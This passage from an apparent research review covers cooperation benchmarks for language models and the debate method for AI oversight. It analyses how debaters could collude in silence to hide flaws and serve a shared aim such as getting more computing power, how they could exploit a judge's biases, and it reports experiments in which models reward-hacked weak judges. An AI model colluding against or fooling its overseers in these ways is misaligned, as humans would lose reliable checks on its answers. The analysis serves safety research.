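The two results can be reconciled. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, which in a one-shot dilemma means defecting. When Cobben and colleagues presented their prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs without stories, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time. Keeping the stories but adding numerical payoffs lowered the rate of best total outcomes by about 11 percentage points. Much of the cooperation in the first benchmark thus comes from how models respond to a realistic situation, and it weakens when the situation looks like a game.

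Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier papers, including *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which suggested that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. In their own results, however, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned before answering. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and how well its choices served both sides. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on their benchmark, but the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 72%, higher than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger reasoning may have made the models in the earlier studies less cooperative, but this is not a reliable rule for later ones. Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026.

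Tewolde and colleagues also changed the games to make cooperation pay. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The second column shows what happens when better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones in the population:

| Change to the game | Six models equally common | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
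| New partner each round, with the partner's record | 32% | not measured |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

Selection of this kind removes the few cooperators in the original games, but in the changed games it removes models that defect when cooperation would give them a higher payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these changes can support full cooperation in equilibrium, at least when partners can see enough of each other's past. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, though, and which of the two the models reach depends on their habits.

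Agreements do not always help. In Cobben and colleagues' games of chicken, both players went straight and crashed in 6% of cases, compared with 38% with binding contracts and 26% with an exchange of messages. Models that learned the other side would swerve often decided to go straight, and since both sides had the same information, both did.

### Does zero-sum training itself reduce cooperation?

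None of these experiments isolates the effect of zero-sum training on later cooperation. Calvano and colleagues rewarded each algorithm for its own profit. Piche and colleagues produced greedy models without using a zero-sum game. Madmoun and Lahlou changed the prompts rather than the model's parameters. Liao and colleagues did not test their competitive model in a game where both sides could gain.

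A model that has practised only against opponents may come to treat every counterpart as one, as Madmoun and Lahlou's agents did after reading pessimistic lessons. Practice on abstract games with numerical payoffs might also encourage the self-interested play that Cobben and colleagues saw when they added numbers to their stories. But a language model can read the rules of each new game. It might learn to plan ahead and predict another player through zero-sum practice, then use these skills to cooperate when the payoffs favour cooperation.

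Liao and colleagues' negotiation game would be a good basis for a controlled comparison. A researcher could first teach several copies of one model the rules and the format for deals, so that the competitive version does not fail for lack of skill. The copies would then train on the same number of games with the same learning method, differing only in λ. Each trained model would play all three versions of the game, and social dilemmas it had never seen, with copies of itself, people and agents from other runs. Including an untrained copy would show whether training changes behaviour at all, and repeating the runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

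The choice of test games matters because a selfish agent and one that wants to beat its partner often act alike. Both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so more defection there would not show that a model had learned to see the world as zero-sum. The table shows what each reward favours if the agent carries it over unchanged to a new game. It uses the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt payoffs from the second section, and the last column is a simple choice between two outcomes:

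| Reward during training | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, partner expected to hunt stag | 5 points each, or 4 for itself and 1 for its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both payoffs (λ = 1) | Cooperate | Stag | 5 each |
| Own payoff (λ = 0) | Defect | Stag | 5 each |
| Own lead (λ = −1) | Defect | Hare | 4 and 1 |

Only an agent that values its lead would give up a point to leave its partner 4 points worse off. If models trained with λ = −1 made that choice more often than models trained with λ = 0, even when told that only their own points count, the zero-sum reward would be the likely cause. If the two groups differed only when the instructions left the goal unclear, stating the payoffs clearly might be enough to correct the behavior.

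## When does safety depend on keeping a game zero-sum?

Some safety methods use one AI system to find another's mistakes, and they can fail if both systems gain by leaving the mistakes unreported. The best-known example is debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors.

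### How debate works

A debate follows five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

After training, developers can stop at the second step and use the answer, because the purpose of the debates is to shape the answers.

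In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. If both are strong debaters, each will have picked the objection most likely to win, so a single debate is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

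The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. Nobody assigns a debater to defend a false answer, and a debater that chooses one gives its opponent an easy way to win.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can check only one number at a time. If Bob disputes the total, Alice must give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob disputes it. After about 20 halvings they reach a single number, which the judge checks. Alice can be sure of winning only if her first answer was correct. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play,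 a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes a mistake.

They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a six-pixel debate. Accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance. Because the experimenters assigned the roles, the results show that honesty had an advantage in the game, but not that training would produce honest debaters.

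### What happens if both debaters can lose

Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which a designer might do to make the debate less competitive. Nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply, so the debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent and both collect the reward.

Penalising both debaters for an unclear debate can also backfire. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the debaters are evenly matched. One notices a serious flaw in the other's answer that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise that debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55% if the judge reaches a verdict, but there is a 10% chance that it would confuse the judge too much to reach one.

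| If the judge is confused | Expected payoff from staying silent | Expected payoff from pointing out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth 0.5 to each | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both debaters lose | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

The debater should point out the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but stay silent if confusion makes both debaters lose. The second result is close and depends on what the 5% means. If the 55% were the overall chance of winning, with the risk of confusion already included, the debater would do better to speak up under either rule.

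The two rules still create different incentives. If confusion counts as a draw, an evenly matched debater gains by raising any flaw that improves its odds in a clear verdict, however likely the judge is to get confused. If confusion makes both debaters lose, the debater in this example gains from raising a flaw only if the chance of confusion is below about 9%. That discourages it from raising subtle flaws, which the judge most needs help to see.

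The second rule also gives the debaters a shared interest in leaving the flaw unmentioned. Pointing it out lowers the other debater's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.405, so both do worse. Under the draw rule, their payoffs always add up to 1, so they can't both gain by staying silent.

Under the draw rule, however, a debater that expects to lose can gain by confusing the judge. Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem in Go, where a player who is behind starts risky fights. They suggest that the judge could give Alice a score anywhere from −1 to 1 and give Bob the negative of it. A move that made the result more uncertain but worse on average would then lower a debater's expected score. A designer can therefore discourage some bad play while keeping the game zero-sum.

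### When debaters want something besides the reward

Training debaters with opposed rewards does not guarantee that they will have opposed aims. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, and a model may end up pursuing something else that correlated with reward.

Suppose each debater's answer has a flaw that the judge will notice only if the other debater points it out. A debater that exposes the other's flaw while its own stays hidden wins 1, and the other loses 1. If both flaws come out, or neither does, each debater wins half the time and averages 0. Now suppose both debaters also value something outside the debate, which happens only if neither flaw comes out. For example, both answers might recommend giving AI systems more computing power than they need. The table gives Alice's payoff first:

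| What the debaters do | Training rewards | Actual payoffs, outside benefit worth 0.5 | Actual payoffs, outside benefit worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expose the flaw | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Alice exposes the flaw | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Only Bob exposes the flaw | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Both stay silent | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

The training rewards add up to zero in every row, but the actual payoffs do not. If the outside benefit is worth 0.5, the debaters are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual silence, but each gains by exposing the other, so debate still works. If the benefit is worth 2, they are in a stag hunt. Mutual silence is now an equilibrium, and a debater prefers silence if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stay silent. A single round of debate can therefore still work when the debaters' shared interests are small, but in repeated debates,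 patient debaters could sustain silence even for the smaller benefit.

Debaters can also share an interest if they learn different proxies for winning. Suppose the judge declares Alice the winner by pressing a button that sends a signal. In training, the signal is sent exactly when the button is pressed, so Alice might learn to value the button being pressed, while Bob learns to value the signal not being sent. Both would then be satisfied if the judge pressed a disconnected button.

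Different beliefs can have a similar effect even when the debaters' aims are exactly opposed. Suppose Alice thinks the judge is 80% likely to accept a claim, and Bob thinks 30%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, Alice expects 0.6 from staking the whole debate on that claim, and Bob expects 0.4. Both prefer this to an even contest, although the claim may have little to do with which answer is right.

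One reply is to use two copies of the same model, which should have similar beliefs and similar stand-ins for winning. This works if each copy wants its own side to win. But if the model has come to value some state of the world regardless of which side it plays, both copies want the same thing, which makes the problem worse.

Copies may also find it easier to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. In the table, two debaters who reasoned this way would compare 0.5 each with 0 each and stay silent. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, so that lies are easier to spot. But this could also help the debaters cooperate, just as reading each other's code can help programs cooperate.

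Conitzer and Oesterheld cite debate as a safety method that relies on competition. They point out that research on when learning agents cooperate is also useful to designers who want to prevent cooperation.

### How much do small outside interests matter?

The effect of a small outside interest can depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models agents that know the right answer to a question with two possible answers. They state their answers in turn, and each earns 1 if the human picks it as the winner, plus a small amount that depends on whether the human ends up right.

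Suppose the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, but the truth is slightly easier to argue for. With two agents, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could tell the truth and win alone. With three agents, the larger side always wins, so the truth's small advantage never matters. The agents' preference for a wrong answer then decides the result, and all three lie. More generally, the agents tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd.

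The pattern reverses if the agents slightly prefer the human to be right but the false answer is easier to argue for. Two debating agents will then both lie, because if only one told the truth, it would lose. Opposed rewards give debaters an incentive to say whatever the judge finds convincing, and that incentive can outweigh a mild preference for honesty.

A debater can pursue another aim even when the debate reaches the correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) model a debater that values both winning and a hidden aim. Several sets of true arguments may win the same debate, and the debater can choose the set that best serves its hidden aim. The opponent has no reason to object if that choice doesn't affect who wins.

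Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to avoid having to know what a model wants. They set out what a developer would need to show about an AI research assistant trained by debate:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues on the work it does.
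4. A small share of errors cannot cause a disaster in that setting.

On this approach, a developer would show that the model isn't passing up reward, without having to identify its goals. Nobody knows how to show this reliably, because training can't reinforce a good argument that the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues say that developers cannot yet make a strong case this way. Their fourth condition also excludes settings where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

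### When neither debater can find the flaw

A debater may fail to expose an error because it can't find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but finding a factor could take an impractically long time on any computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob, her opponent, knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and a dishonest debater can win by exploiting it.

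*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a different zero-sum game. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she has the direction right. Bob's final payoff is the negative of Alice's. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice has no reliable way to profit from his uncertainty.

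Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds, Alice almost always gives the correct answer, on two conditions. The AI must be able to answer the smaller claims in an honest argument, and the conclusion must be stable, meaning that small errors in those claims rarely change it. For example, if two thirds of studies show that a drug works, flaws in a few of them won't reverse the majority. An argument that fails if any one of many steps is wrong is much less stable. When only unstable arguments are available, the game rejects true claims along with false ones. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.)

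### Would cooperating debaters learn faster?

Most debate theory assumes that debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, and argues that competition is not always the best way for them to learn it.

In one example, a proposer and a critic face the same question repeatedly. The proposer keeps its answer and argument until it loses. With one of the two available arguments, the critic's reply alone decides the verdict. If the critic always confirms the proposer's answer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and this argument never loses, so it repeats its mistake forever. This happens at least a quarter of the time.

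The lazy critic is still optimal when judged by its worst-case number of losses, because in the worst case the proposer has an argument that no reply can beat, and every critic loses every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging the critic by regret, which here counts only the losses it could have avoided. A critic that minimises regret challenges every answer, and the pair then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

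Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem in which opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. But opposed debaters don't have to do this badly. The right answers to all but one of the questions are so hard to defend that even the best proposer loses half the time when it gives them. This sets such a low standard for worst-case regret that a proposer can meet it even by guessing every time on the remaining question. A proposer that remembered the judge's earlier verdict on that question would also meet the standard, and would be wrong at most once.

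The cooperating debaters also start with an advantage, because they are assumed to share the goal of giving correct answers. A safety method has to produce that goal, or at least the behaviour that would follow from it. Cooperating debaters still need a good judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes even then.

### What experiments have found

The best evidence for training with opposed rewards comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a reward of 1 − r when the solver received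 r.

With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The solver also kept its accuracy as training went on, which matters because a developer who can't check the answers won't know when to stop training. Part of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the solver.

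The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for detailed explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. When they prompted the models to behave in misaligned ways, training still raised accuracy, and more so with debate than without. This is encouraging, but an aim set by a prompt may be easier to override than one learned in training.

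Human judges have biases as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. However, the researchers had selected debates in which a trick swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore had no chance to point out the trick, and such rebuttals are the main protection that debate is supposed to offer.

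Criticism can help a judge even when the game isn't zero-sum. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested untrained critics that could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, under rules that let both sides win. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. A single critique did about as well as a longer exchange. The experiment doesn't show what critics would learn to do if they were trained under these rules.

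Kenton and colleagues compared debate only with training that had no critic, so their results don't show whether a critic that shared the solver's reward would have done worse. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues that debaters should share rewards because competition encourages fake evidence and overconfident claims. Under its proposal, both debaters benefit when a message reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. To use that as a training reward, a developer needs a way to measure progress towards the truth. If the only measure is the verdict of a judge who can be fooled, both debaters gain by fooling the judge, and neither has a reason to reveal the deception.
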